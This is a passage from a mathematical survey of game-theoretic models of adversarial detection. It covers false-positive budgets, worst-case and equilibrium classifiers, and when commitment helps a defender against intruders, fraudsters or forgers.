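Among the events that the defender inspects at random, the attacker thus chooses in the same proportions as harmless users. The likelihood ratio *q*(*f*)/*p*(*f*) is the same for all of these events, so the ranking behind the Neyman-Pearson test cannot separate them. However, the attacker imitates harmless users only on the most rewarding events. Unless the penalty for false alarms is very small, one can find the attacker's mix by going through the events from highest reward to lowest and giving each a probability of λ/*d* times its frequency among harmless users, until the probabilities add up to 1. The last event gets whatever probability remains.

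Dritsoula and colleagues illustrate this with a server that harmless users access 20 times on average in 100 periods. One user in five is an attacker, who earns 1 for each access and loses 120 if detected. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm. By their formulas, the attacker accesses the server at least 23 times, and usually not much more often. The defender inspects nobody with 23 accesses or fewer, and each further access raises the detection probability by 1/120. Even a user who accesses the server in all 100 periods, which a harmless user would practically never do, escapes detection 36% of the time. Dritsoula and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive, but it happens because a detection probability of 64% already makes 100 accesses no better for the attacker than 23. If the defender inspected such users more often, attackers would stop making so many accesses, and the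 extra inspections would catch only harmless users.

The three upload sizes show the effect of increasing the penalty for false alarms. Suppose for now that the intruder keeps the reward when detected, as in this game, and that the penalty for detection is 10.

| λ | Small inspected | Medium inspected | Large inspected | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 10% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
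| 10 to 100 | 0% | 40% | 90% | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 5 |
| Above 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

At λ = 50, the attacker sends a medium upload 45% of the time and a large one 5% of the time, the same nine-to-one ratio as among harmless users. The other 50% are small uploads, which the defender doesn't inspect. The attacker's payoff stays constant over wide ranges of prices and jumps between them. Dritsoula and colleagues found the same pattern in their own calculations and concluded that an attacker needs to know only roughly what false alarms cost the defender.

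They also varied the reward. When it is very large compared with the penalty for detection, the attacker always attacks at full strength and accepts being caught every time. Their example is click fraud, in which a website's owner fakes clicks on its advertisements. If the most expensive advertisements pay enough, the owner may as well target those and risk being caught immediately.

### When detection takes the reward away

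Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, consider it unreasonable in many applications, such as bank fraud, that the attacker keeps the reward and pays a fixed cost. They let the attacker gain *R*(*f*) from an undetected attack and lose *L*(*f*) from a detected one, where both can vary freely from one attack to another. (They also allow for several types of attacker with different aims.) With a single type, the smallest detection probability that holds the attacker to a payoff of *G* is

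*c*(*f*) = max{(*R*(*f*) − *G*)/(*R*(*f*) + *L*(*f*)), 0}.

If a detected attacker gets nothing, *L*(*f*) is zero and the formula becomes 1 − *G*/*R*(*f*), which is the rule for the defender who commits first, with *G* in place of *V*. When penalties vary, thresholds on the reward no longer work in general, because two attacks with the same reward may require different detection probabilities. Roussillon and Loiseau instead use thresholds on the detection probability. The defender draws a number between 0 and 1 and flags every event whose detection probability is at least that high.

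They applied this to 284,807 card payments that European customers made in September 2013. In their version, a thief gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it, while blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of its amount. Because there were about 580 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, even a small fraction greatly affects how often the bank should block. If the fraction is 0.6%, the bank should block payments of €700 about 90% of the time, so a thief can expect roughly €70 per attempt. If it is 7.4%, the bank should block them only about 10% of the time, and the thief can expect roughly €630. They chose these payoffs to illustrate the equilibrium, not to provide a system that a bank could use as it stands.

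The intruder in the original upload example also gets nothing when caught. Suppose that this intruder and the defender move simultaneously, with the same rewards and the same 5% false-positive budget as before. The attacker must choose a mix that leaves the defender indifferent between inspecting medium and large uploads. If the attacker sends medium uploads with probability *m* and large ones with probability *l*, inspecting every medium upload prevents an expected loss of 5*m* and uses nine percentage points of the budget. Inspecting every large upload prevents a loss of 10*l* and uses one point. The two are equally worthwhile per point of budget when

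5*m*/9 = 10*l*/1, and therefore *m* = 18*l*.

The attacker never sends small uploads, which bring only 1. It sends medium uploads with probability 18/19 and large ones with probability 1/19. With no inspection, this mix would earn 100/19, or 5.26, on average. Each point of the budget reduces that by 0.526, whether the defender uses it on medium or large uploads. Using all five points reduces it to 2.63, the same value as when the defender commits first.

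The attacker sends eighteen medium uploads for every large one, while harmless users send nine. An undetected large attack does twice as much damage as a medium one, so the defender would concentrate on large uploads if the attacker used them as often as harmless users do. An attacker who copied the nine-to-one ratio would earn 2.5 instead of 2.63, because the defender would inspect every large upload and use the rest of the budget on medium ones. Exact imitation thus results from the fixed penalty for detection. When the attacker instead forfeits the reward, each event's share of the attacks is proportional to its harmless frequency divided by its reward.

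### The value of an extra sensor

Dritsoula and colleagues also used their game to ask when a defender should pay for another source of data. In their example, a company monitors how often each user accesses a valuable server over two periods. A second sensor would show whether an unusually high share of the user's attempts to connect to other machines fail, which is typical of someone scanning a network for weak spots. The attacker gains 1 for each access to the server, plus 4.1 for an aggressive scan that produces many failures or 2 for a quieter one. The attacker loses 1 if detected, and the defender loses 1 for each false alarm. One user in five is an attacker. Harmless users access the server with probability 30% in each period, and 20% of them have a high share of failures.

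With only the first sensor, the attacker always scans aggressively, because doing so brings a higher payoff at no extra risk. Secretly adding the second sensor raises the defender's payoff, but it falls again once the attacker finds out and adapts while the defender keeps the same classifier. When both sides know about both sensors and play the new equilibrium, the defender is still better off than with one sensor but loses much of the gain. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that the most successful feature is one the attacker doesn't know about, and that a feature attackers can easily discover may not be worth adding.

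How much of the benefit remains depends on the payoffs. In this example, an aggressive scan is worth 2.1 more to the attacker than a quiet one, and detection reduces the payoff by only 1, so the attacker has no reason to scan quietly even if the defender is certain to detect the aggressive scan. The attacker's expected payoff is 5.1 with or without the second sensor. The second sensor still lowers the false-positive rate. With one sensor, the defender flags every user who accesses the server in both periods, including 9% of harmless users. The second sensor lets the defender flag only those who also have many failed connections, which reduces the share to 1.8% if the two habits are unrelated. If detection reduced the attacker's payoff by more, the second sensor might also lead attackers to choose the quiet scan.

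### The case for an equilibrium with realistic payoffs

Dritsoula and colleagues offer their model as an alternative to two kinds of earlier work. Some researchers had assumed that attacker and defender have exactly opposite aims and designed classifiers for the worst case, an approach Dritsoula and colleagues consider too pessimistic in practice. A real attacker wants to profit from the attack as well as avoid detection, and the defender wants to limit false alarms, which do not matter to the attacker. Others, including Dalvi and colleagues, had computed best responses in which each side adapts only once. A classifier designed this way works against the expected attack, but the attacker may then change again, whereas in an equilibrium the attacker would gain nothing by changing.

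This game is closer to a worst-case model than it first appears. The false-alarm cost depends on the classifier and on harmless users, so the choice of attack does not affect it. Adding that cost to the attacker's payoff therefore gives a zero-sum game with the same best responses, which means the original game is strategically zero-sum. In equilibrium the defender uses a maxmin strategy, as in a worst-case model. Roussillon and Loiseau note that a defender who committed first would also use one.

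The defender's maxmin strategy limits the loss from any attacker, including one that doesn't play optimally, such as an automated script that never adapts. This helps answer Dalvi and colleagues' complaint that game theory gives no guidance when attackers don't play optimally. But a defender who knew that the script always does the same thing could catch it more often with a different strategy. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest first looking for attackers with a consistent pattern, then using the equilibrium strategy against the rest.

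It is harder to say whether attackers would randomise in the right proportions. Dritsoula and colleagues cite studies that found professional athletes vary their play about as often as the equilibrium predicts, probably because they had learned their opponents' habits rather than calculated anything. Athletes see the result of every attempt, whereas an intruder may not find out which uploads the monitor inspected. The defender's equilibrium strategy does not depend on such learning, but it does require an estimate of how common attacks are, because λ includes the ratio of harmless users to attackers.

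## Zero-sum and worst-case testing, where the attacker wants only to evade

The equilibria in the last section depend on what attackers gain from each attack, which a defender may be unable to find out. A simpler approach is to assume that the attacker wants only to avoid detection, which makes the game zero-sum. The defender then looks for the test that detects the most under the worst available attack while keeping false positives within the limit. Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, assume the attacker has full knowledge of the situation because that is the worst case for the decision maker. They compare their game with robust hypothesis testing, which doesn't require an attacker. In robust testing, the statistician knows each distribution only approximately and prepares for the least favorable ones close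 to the estimates.

### When every attack pays the same

An attacker with no preferences is a limiting case of the formula for the committed classifier. If every action is worth the same amount *R*, the inspection probability 1 − *V*/*R* is the same for every event. The optimal classifier therefore flags every event with probability φ and detects a fraction φ of attacks.

As in the example with three traffic patterns, no classifier can guarantee more, because the attacker can copy the proportions of harmless traffic. Watching for a month before deciding doesn't help, because a month of perfectly imitated traffic has the same distribution as a month of harmless traffic. Extra sensors don't help either if the attacker can imitate what they record.

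Detection therefore requires that something stop the attacker from imitating harmless users perfectly. In the example with three upload sizes, the reward discourages imitation. An intruder who copied the user's mix of 90% small, 9% medium and 1% large uploads would set off the alarm only 5% of the time, but would earn 1.16 per upload against the optimal classifier, while medium and large uploads earn 2.63. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, too, attackers imitate harmless users only on the most rewarding events.

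An attacker who wants only to evade has no such reason to stand out, so the model has to restrict the possible attacks. One way is to specify a set of distributions the attacker can produce that excludes the harmless one. Another is to start from what the attack would naturally look like and limit how far the attacker may alter it.

### Preparing for the attack that is hardest to detect

Suppose the intruder needs at least 40% of the uploads to be medium or large to finish the job, and otherwise cares only about evasion. The attack that is hardest to detect makes exactly 40% of the uploads medium or large and keeps the nine-to-one ratio of medium to large found among harmless uploads.

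| Upload | Share of harmless hours | Share under the hardest attack | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Medium | 9% | 36% | 4 |
| Large | 1% | 4% | 4 |

A defender who inspects half of all medium and large uploads reaches exactly the 5% false-positive limit and catches at least 20% of attacks, whichever permitted mix the intruder chooses. The intruder can limit detection to 20% by using the mix in the table, because each percentage point of false positives then yields at most four points of detection. Statisticians call such a mix a least favourable distribution. Pan and colleagues report that in robust testing, too, the minimax solution is the best test between the least favourable distributions. When only evasion counts, missing a large upload is no worse than missing a medium one, so this defender inspects both equally often. The optimal classifier for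 an intruder with rewards of 5 and 10 inspected 47% of medium uploads and 74% of large ones.

A detection rate of 20% is still low, but the defender may be able to watch for many hours before deciding. Researchers then ask how fast the probability of a miss falls as observations accumulate. If the *n* observations are independent and the false-positive rate stays at a fixed level, the Chernoff-Stein lemma states that the best test's miss probability falls roughly like exp(−*nD*), where

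*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*f*) ln(*p*(*f*)/*q*(*f*)).

This quantity is called the relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when *p* and *q* are the same and grows as they differ more. The rate at which an error falls is its error exponent. For the mix in the table the exponent is 0.226, so in the long run each extra hour reduces the probability of a miss by about 20%. The exponent is the same whether the false-positive limit is 5% or 1%, though the stricter limit means more misses for the same number of hours.

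These calculations assume that the attacker picks one distribution and keeps to it. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) traces the study of more flexible attackers to Brandão, Harrow, Lee and Peres, whose attacker uses past observations to choose the distribution of the next observation. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the attacker also sees the detector's past internal states, and the detector has only a fixed number of states to store what it has learned. Pan and colleagues let the detector stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so their attacker tries to prolong the test.

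### The source identification game

Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi developed the approach that limits how far the attacker may alter the data, beginning with *The Source Identification Game* in 2013. One of their applications is image forensics, where an analyst wants to know whether a picture came from a camera or a scanner, or whether somebody has processed it. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) restates the game with two sources, a harmless one that produces symbols with distribution *p* and a second with distribution *q*. The attacker takes a sequence of *n* symbols from the second source and alters it, within a set average distortion per symbol, so that the defender will attribute it to the first. The defender must keep the false-positive probability below exp(−λ*n*), for some chosen λ, and the attacker's payoff is the probability of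 a miss.

The defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs. Under these rules, one test is best in the long run, whatever the attacker does. It flags the sequence if the divergence between the observed shares and *p* exceeds a threshold, which approaches λ as *n* grows.

A harmless source produces a given set of shares with probability of about exp(−*nD*), where *D* is the divergence of those shares from *p*. If *D* is below λ, always flagging those shares would break the false-positive limit. The defender can flag every set of shares with *D* above λ without breaking the limit, because the number of possible sets grows much more slowly than the exponential terms shrink. The best test therefore flags everything that the limit allows, whatever the attacker does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The attacker knows that a rational defender will use this test, and so uses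 the permitted distortion to bring the shares as close to *p* as possible.

Barni and Tondi then ask how much distortion makes detection impossible, even with unlimited data. They call this amount the security margin and show that it equals the earth mover distance between the two distributions. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of soil, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both the amount of soil moved and how far it travels.

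Suppose an intruder's software naturally produces the mix in the table above, and changing an upload by one size category counts as one unit of distortion. To match harmless traffic, the intruder has to change 27% of the uploads from medium to small, at one unit each, and 3% from large to small, at two units each, for an average of 0.33 units per upload. If the distortion limit is at least that high, the intruder can become indistinguishable from a harmless user. With a lower limit, some difference remains, and the defender will find it given enough observations.

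*Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) covers the case where the players know the distributions only from samples. This generally favours the attacker, but the security margin stays the same in the 2014 analysis.

The margin describes long-run behavior and is less informative about a single hour of traffic. The false-positive limit in this game also becomes stricter as the sequence gets longer, whereas an ordinary budget stays fixed at, say, 5%. Because the test uses only the share of uploads of each size, an intruder who sends all the medium uploads between two and three in the morning could pass it.

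### An attacker who also alters harmless data

The games discussed so far assume that the attacker cannot alter harmless data. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) drops this assumption and lets the attacker distort attack sequences by up to Δ₁ per symbol and harmless ones by up to Δ₀. For example, someone who removes a camera's characteristic noise pattern from one picture may want to plant it in another to implicate the camera's owner. In network security, an attacker can overwhelm a monitor's operators by flooding it with synthetic traffic.

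The false-positive rate now depends on the attacker as well as the defender, so a limit on it needs a new definition. Tondi and colleagues require the defender to respect the limit under every permitted alteration of harmless data. The defender considers every sequence that an attacker could have turned into the observed one within Δ₀, picks the one that looks most harmless, and raises an alarm if even that one diverges too much from *p*. This test is again dominant in the long run. To use it, the defender must know *p* and Δ₀ but not the attack distribution *q*. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026) treats uncertain distributions in a similar way. In its version with a limit on errors, the defender works out the worst case for the limit separately from the worst case for the objective.

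Tondi and colleagues also found a dominant strategy for the attacker, which is to pick at random among the kinds of alteration that the distortion limit allows. Two alterations are of the same kind if, for every pair of symbols, they replace the first with the second the same number of times. The number of kinds grows only as a power of the sequence length, so a random pick hits the most damaging kind often enough to give the same error exponent as always choosing it. The attacker doesn't have to know the classifier or even the two distributions.

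However, that conclusion applies to exponents, and a factor that disappears from an exponent can still be enormous. With three kinds of event and 100 observations, the proof shows only that the best alteration succeeds at most about a trillion times as often as the random one. So at ordinary sequence lengths, an attacker may still gain a lot from knowing the classifier.

If the distortion measure is a metric, only the sum of the two limits matters. The defender can't reliably separate the sources when their earth mover distance is at most Δ₀ + Δ₁. In the upload example, an intruder who can shift harmless traffic by 0.1 units needs to shift the attack traffic by only 0.23 units instead of 0.33. Tondi and colleagues obtained the same condition for a version in which the defender minimises a weighted sum of both errors. The defender then no longer has a dominant strategy and must work out the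 best response to the expected attack.

### When some attacks cost more than others

Yasodharan and Loiseau keep the set of possible attack distributions but assign the attacker a penalty for each one. For instance, forging a fingerprint well takes more work than forging it badly. They analyse one game that penalises false alarms and another, which they call the Neyman-Pearson game, that sets a fixed limit on them.

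In the Neyman-Pearson game, the attacker chooses a distribution *q* from a set *Q* that excludes the harmless distribution *p*, then draws *n* independent events from *q*. The defender chooses a randomised classifier that labels the whole sequence and has a false-positive rate of at most φ. The attacker's payoff is the probability of a miss minus the cost of *q*, and the defender's payoff is minus the probability of a miss. The cost makes the game non-zero-sum, but because it doesn't depend on the classifier, the game is still strategically zero-sum, like the one in the last section.

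Both players have infinitely many strategies, so the usual existence theorem for finite games doesn't apply. Yasodharan and Loiseau use a fixed-point theorem for games with compact strategy sets (closed and bounded, in simple cases) and continuous payoffs. It guarantees an equilibrium in which the attacker may randomise over *Q*. Any fixed mix by the attacker gives each sequence a probability, and the defender's best response is the Neyman-Pearson test of *p* against those probabilities. In every equilibrium, the defender uses this single test rather than randomising among several.

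If there are only two kinds of event, and every possible attack makes the same one more common, the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's mix of attacks. The best test counts that event and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold set by the false-positive limit.

#### Why the cheapest attack sets the error rate

Suppose that one attack in *Q*, called *q*\*, costs less than all the others. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove, as their main result, that for long sequences the probability of a miss at equilibrium falls with exponent *D*(*p*‖*q*\*), under a further assumption explained below. A defender who knew that the attack would be *q*\* would get the same exponent.

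With enough observations, the defender detects nearly all attacks, including any that are harder to detect than *q*\*. The attacker's possible gain from better evasion therefore shrinks towards zero, while the extra cost of departing from *q*\* stays the same. Eventually the attacker has no reason to use anything far from *q*\*. If all attacks cost nothing, as in pure minimax testing, the attacker uses whichever attack is hardest to detect.

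The difference can be large. In one of their numerical examples, harmless users produce ones half the time and zeros otherwise. The attacker can choose any share of ones from 70% to 80%, and 80% has the lowest attack cost. With a false-positive limit of 10%, the computed exponent approached the predicted 0.223. Without costs, the attacker would choose 70%, and the exponent would be 0.087. The defender would then need about 2.6 times as many observations to reach the same very low miss probability.

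How soon the attacker settles on the lowest-cost option depends on the cost function. When Yasodharan and Loiseau replaced a cost proportional to the distance from 80% with a thousandth of the squared distance, the attacker needed much longer sequences before giving up on evasion. Their game with a penalty for false alarms has a similar transition. With 200 observations, the best response to an attacker at 80% was to raise an alarm at around 133 ones, but the attacker's best response to that threshold was 70%. No pair of fixed choices was stable. With 250 observations and a threshold of 166, the attacker's best response was to stay at 80%.

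#### A prediction that fails

In the game that penalizes false alarms, the theory also predicts the exponent of a test between *p* and *q*\*, but this exponent is smaller because both kinds of error count. Yasodharan and Loiseau checked this with 10 to 300 observations and an attacker whose penalty was again lowest at 80% ones. The exponent approached 0.054, as predicted.

The further assumption is that every attack in *Q* is closer in relative entropy to the cheapest attack than to harmless behaviour. A numerical test deliberately violated this assumption by letting the attacker choose any share of ones from 60% to 90%, with 90% the cheapest. The theory would give an exponent of 0.111, but the computed values levelled off at about 0.032, so the defender would need roughly 3.5 times as many observations as predicted.

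The reason is that a test designed to separate 50% from 90% sets its threshold at about 73%. An attacker at 60% falls below this threshold and is classified as harmless, and further observations only make a miss more certain. In this experiment, moving from 90% to 60% cost the attacker 0.9, while an almost certain miss was worth nearly 1. The defender therefore has to move the threshold closer to 50%, which makes it harder to reduce both kinds of error together. The exponent was about 0.023 when the move cost 0.6 and about 0.011 when it cost 0.09. A defender who ignored the costs and prepared for an attacker at 60% would expect an exponent of about 0.005.

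This failure may be less common under a fixed false-positive limit. With two kinds of event, the line approaches the harmless 50% as observations accumulate, so an attacker at 60% eventually falls on the side that the classifier flags. Yasodharan and Loiseau suspect that a weaker assumption would be enough in that case, but believe the full assumption is needed when there are more kinds of event.

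### Worst-case detectors in practice

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) applies the zero-sum approach to a common type of classifier, which flags a case if a weighted sum of its measurements exceeds a threshold. The attacker can alter only attack data, within a limit on the average squared change. The defender maximises detection while keeping false positives below a limit. Farokhi assumes that both kinds of data follow bell curves, which makes each side's best response easy to compute. The two sides then adjust to each other in ever smaller steps until they reach an equilibrium.

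He tested the method on health records of 70,000 people. The imagined attacker has heart disease and forges medical documents to pass a life insurance test, making as few changes as possible. The false-positive limit was 10%.

| Situation | False positives | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Forgery against the ordinary classifier | 10.1% | 97.6% |
| Forgery against the equilibrium classifier | 8.7% | 63.0% |

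The ordinary classifier catches fewer forgers than flagging 10% of people at random, which would miss 90% of forgers but could not be evaded by forgery. The equilibrium classifier does much better than both, but it still misses almost two thirds of forgers. This may be partly because Farokhi considers only classifiers that use a single fixed weighted sum, without randomising. But the attacker is also limited to linear changes, and Farokhi notes that a more flexible attacker could do more damage.

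*OT-DETECT* (Das and Ganguly, 2026) describes a newer detector for power grids, water systems and other computer-controlled machinery. Such systems often run a model that predicts the next sensor readings, and the detector examines the differences between prediction and measurement. Das and Ganguly collect one sample of these differences during normal operation and another under attack. For each of the two samples, they consider the set of all distributions within a certain earth mover's distance of it. A linear program finds the pair of distributions, one from each set, that overlap the most, and the detector uses the test that best separates them. It keeps a running score of the evidence for an attack, never letting it fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Das and Ganguly prove an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm within a given period.

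They simulated a system of four connected water tanks and compared the detector with one designed for bell-curve noise. Against mild attacks with such noise, both detectors took about the same time to raise an alarm. The new detector was faster against stronger attacks, and clearly faster when the noise didn't follow a bell curve. In one set of runs, its average delay was about 46 time steps for a fairly mild attack and about two for a strong one. It raised an alarm before the attack began in 6% and 10% of those runs, respectively.

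The detector needs no model of the attacker's motives or methods, but it needs examples of attacks. In the main experiments with Gaussian noise, the permitted distance around each sample was 0.001, while the samples were between 0.43 and 0.95 apart. The worst case was therefore very close to the recorded attacks. The simulated attacker also followed a fixed pattern and never responded to the detector. When Das and Ganguly increased the permitted distances until the two sets overlapped, the detector became so conservative that it failed to detect attacks. This is the limiting case again, since overlapping sets include an attacker who behaves exactly like the undisturbed system.

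### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Dritsoula and colleagues object that worst-case design is too pessimistic, because real attackers also want to profit. In Yasodharan and Loiseau's example, a defender prepares for an attacker who produces 70% ones, but real attackers prefer 80%, which is easier for them. The defender therefore plans for 2.6 times as many observations as necessary. If each observation takes an hour and data are leaking throughout, more data will leak during the extra observations.

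The usual reply, that defenders rarely know what attackers want, is more convincing in some applications than in others. Roussillon and Loiseau point out that in fraud it is reasonable to take the attacker's gain as the defender's loss, or a fraction of it, and a bank can tell that loss from the payment. Yasodharan and Loiseau think that defenders can estimate the costs of tampering with images or biometric data, at least to some extent. A saboteur's gain from a misleading reading in a water tank is harder to estimate.

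Yet assuming that all rewards are equal isn't necessarily safer for a defender who doesn't know them. In the example with three upload sizes, that assumption leads the defender to inspect 5% of the uploads of each size, which lets the intruder earn 9.5 instead of 2.63. The resulting test guarantees the highest detection rate but doesn't account for how much damage the missed attacks do. The classifier that takes rewards into account, however, detects none of the attacks by an intruder who is satisfied with small uploads.

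Even a poor estimate of the rewards can be better than none. Suppose the defender keeps the classifier designed for rewards of 1, 5 and 10, but the true rewards are different. Inspecting 5% of uploads of every size would limit the intruder to a lower payoff than this classifier does only if small uploads were worth more than 95% as much as the most valuable size. Otherwise the classifier based on the wrong rewards does at least as well. Inspecting every size at the same rate therefore works best when the defender can't tell which attacks are more valuable, or has reason to think they are all worth about the same.

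Worst-case models that restrict the attacker also depend on an estimate of what attacks are worth. Under a distortion limit, the attacker faces no penalty for any change up to the limit and gains nothing from a larger one. The defender has to know this limit instead of the rewards. Pan and colleagues assume that the defender knows it, and Das and Ganguly let the designer choose the permitted distances. If the limit is too low, real attackers can go beyond it. If it is so high that an attack can match harmless behaviour exactly, the guaranteed detection rate falls back to φ.

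## When moving first changes the result

In the upload example, the attacker's expected payoff is 2.63 whether the defender commits to a classifier first or both sides choose at the same time. This follows from a general theorem, which means that many defenders do not need to find out whether attackers study the detector before acting. However, the result depends on the payoffs and does not hold in some games that look very similar.

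### Why the order usually doesn't matter under a budget

Suppose there are finitely many kinds of event and the attacker chooses *f* with probability *q*(*f*). Against a classifier *c*, the attacker expects

Σ *q*(*f*)(1 − *c*(*f*))*R*(*f*).

If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the best *q* against a known *c*. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender would pick the best *c* against a known *q*. The attacker does at least as well in the first case, because knowing the other side's choice can only help. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) makes the point that, in zero-sum games generally, following is never worse than leading. The two are equally good exactly when a Nash equilibrium exists.

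Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium when both players can randomise freely over finitely many actions. It still applies when a false-positive budget limits how the defender can randomise. If two classifiers respect the budget, so does any mixture of them, because its false-positive rate is a weighted average of theirs. The admissible classifiers therefore form a convex set. This set is also compact (closed and bounded) and has finitely many corners, and every admissible classifier is a mixture of the classifiers at those corners. One can treat the corner classifiers as the defender's actions and apply the theorem directly.

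In the upload example, one corner classifier flags every large upload and 4/9 of medium ones, and another flags 5/9 of medium uploads and no large ones. Each flags exactly 5% of harmless events. A defender who uses the first 74% of the time and the second 26% of the time flags 47% of medium uploads and 74% of large ones, the same rates as the optimal classifier. In equilibrium, the attacker mixes eighteen medium uploads for every large one, and earns 2.63 even if they announce this mix in advance.

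The proof requires that whether a classifier meets the false-positive limit depend only on the classifier. This holds in the model of Petrova and colleagues because harmless events come from a fixed distribution. An attacker who can also alter harmless events could otherwise change which classifiers are admissible, but Tondi and colleagues prevent this by requiring the limit to hold under every permitted alteration. The proof also holds when the limit applies strictly to each draw. In the upload example, this strict limit raises the attacker's payoff to 5, whichever side moves first.

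The order of moves also does not matter if the defender has an extra penalty that depends only on the classifier, such as the false-alarm penalty in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues. Such a game is strategically zero-sum, and the defender's losses are the same in the zero-sum version. The defender therefore faces the same problem whether it moves first or at the same time as the attacker, provided that the penalty for a mixture of classifiers is the average of the penalties for its parts.

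### Costs that depend on the attack

An extra loss that depends on the attacker's choice has a different effect. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) gives an example with the following payoffs, listing the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 3 | 10, 1 |
| Down | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

Up is better for the row player in both columns, so with simultaneous moves the column player expects Up and picks Left. Each gets 3. If the row player instead commits to playing Up with probability 1/3, the column player is indifferent between Left and Right, and the row player gets 9.33 on average if the column player picks Right.

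Subtracting 8 from the row player's payoffs in the right-hand column leaves 2 and 1. Up is still better in both columns by the same margin, so the Nash equilibrium doesn't change. But the row player no longer benefits from steering the column player to Right, so the best commitment is Up, for a payoff of 3. A player who moves simultaneously takes the opponent's choice as given and can ignore anything that depends only on that choice, but a leader has to take it into account because the leader's move influences the choice.

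In the upload example, suppose that every attempted large upload adds 4 to the defender's loss for cleanup, even if the monitor catches it. With simultaneous moves, both sides keep the same strategies as before, and since one attack in nineteen is large, the defender's average loss rises by 0.21. A defender who commits first can inspect large uploads very slightly more often than the optimal classifier does. The attacker then prefers medium uploads, and the extra loss almost disappears.

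A strategically zero-sum game can therefore still reward commitment. Leonardos and Melolidakis give another example, in which both players get 0 in the only Nash equilibrium, but a row player who commits to an even mix gets 2.5. The same effect could occur in the games of Yasodharan and Loiseau, where a difficult forgery lowers only the attacker's payoff. A defender who moved first might therefore accept a slightly weaker test if it led attackers to choose forgeries that are easy to make and easy to detect.

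### When some attacks do disproportionate harm

So far the defender has lost whatever the attacker gained, or a fixed multiple of it. Suppose instead that an undetected large upload contains customer records. The attacker still gains 10, but the defender loses 100 in fines and compensation. The defender still loses 1 and 5 from undetected small and medium uploads, respectively.

With simultaneous moves, the attacker's mix again has to make medium and large uploads equally worth inspecting per point of the budget. If *m* and *l* are the probabilities of the two sizes, this now requires

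5*m*/9 = 100*l*, and therefore *m* = 180*l*.

The attacker sends one large upload for every 180 medium ones. The classifier, for its part, has to leave the attacker indifferent, and the attacker's rewards haven't changed. The defender therefore still inspects 47% of medium uploads and 74% of large ones. A medium attack now costs the defender 2.63 on average and a large one 26.3, because about a quarter of large uploads get through. The average loss is

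(180 × 2.63 + 26.3)/181 = 2.76.

A defender who commits can do better by inspecting 75% of large uploads and 47.2% of medium ones, which also uses the whole budget. The attacker then expects 2.5 from a large upload and 2.64 from a medium one, and therefore sends a medium one, so the defender loses 2.64. The defender can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 2.63 by narrowing the gap between the attacker's two expected payoffs. The loss cannot go below 2.63, because the attacker can get at least that much against any admissible classifier, and in every attack the defender loses at least as much as the attacker gains.

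Moving first gains the defender only 0.13 here, and the gain would stay below 0.15 however much harm a large upload did. The attacker in the simultaneous game already avoids large uploads, knowing that the defender would concentrate on them if they became more common. Moving first helps the defender much more when the most profitable attack is the least harmful. For example, if large uploads contain old files that the attacker can sell but the defender hardly needs to protect, the defender wants the attacker to take those files.

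| Defender's loss from an undetected large upload | Simultaneous moves | Defender commits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.63 |

All six results come from essentially the same classifier. A defender who moves first adjusts it only very slightly, in one direction or the other, to break the attacker's tie.

That adjustment is risky when missing a large upload loses the defender 100. If the attacker values large uploads even slightly more than the defender believes, the attacker switches to them and the defender's loss jumps to about 26. A more cautious defender can ignore the attacker's rewards and minimise the worst expected loss. Inspecting 44.8% of medium uploads and 97.2% of large ones limits that loss to 2.76 for both sizes. The expected loss in the simultaneous game is the same, but this limit holds whatever the attacker wants. The defender therefore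 gains the extra 0.13 from commitment only by knowing the attacker's preferences accurately.

In a zero-sum game, limiting the attacker's gain and limiting the defender's loss are the same task. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the two can require different strategies in other games. In one of their examples, the attacker values three targets equally, but the defender benefits more from protecting some than others. Spreading the patrols evenly minimises the attacker's gain, but coverage of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 maximises the defender's worst-case payoff.

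### What commitment guarantees

In all the examples above, a defender who committed did at least as well as one who moved simultaneously. This holds for two-player games in general, and *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves it in a form that covers more than ordinary mixed strategies. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader can get at least its payoff from any Nash equilibrium by committing to its strategy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so the follower either plays it or picks another best response that is at least as good for the leader.

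Without that convention, the leader may have a range of equilibrium payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir find that the lowest and highest payoffs in this range are at least as high as the lowest and highest Nash payoffs, respectively. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. Most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, so the result may not apply to several intruders who respond to one another as well as to the detector.

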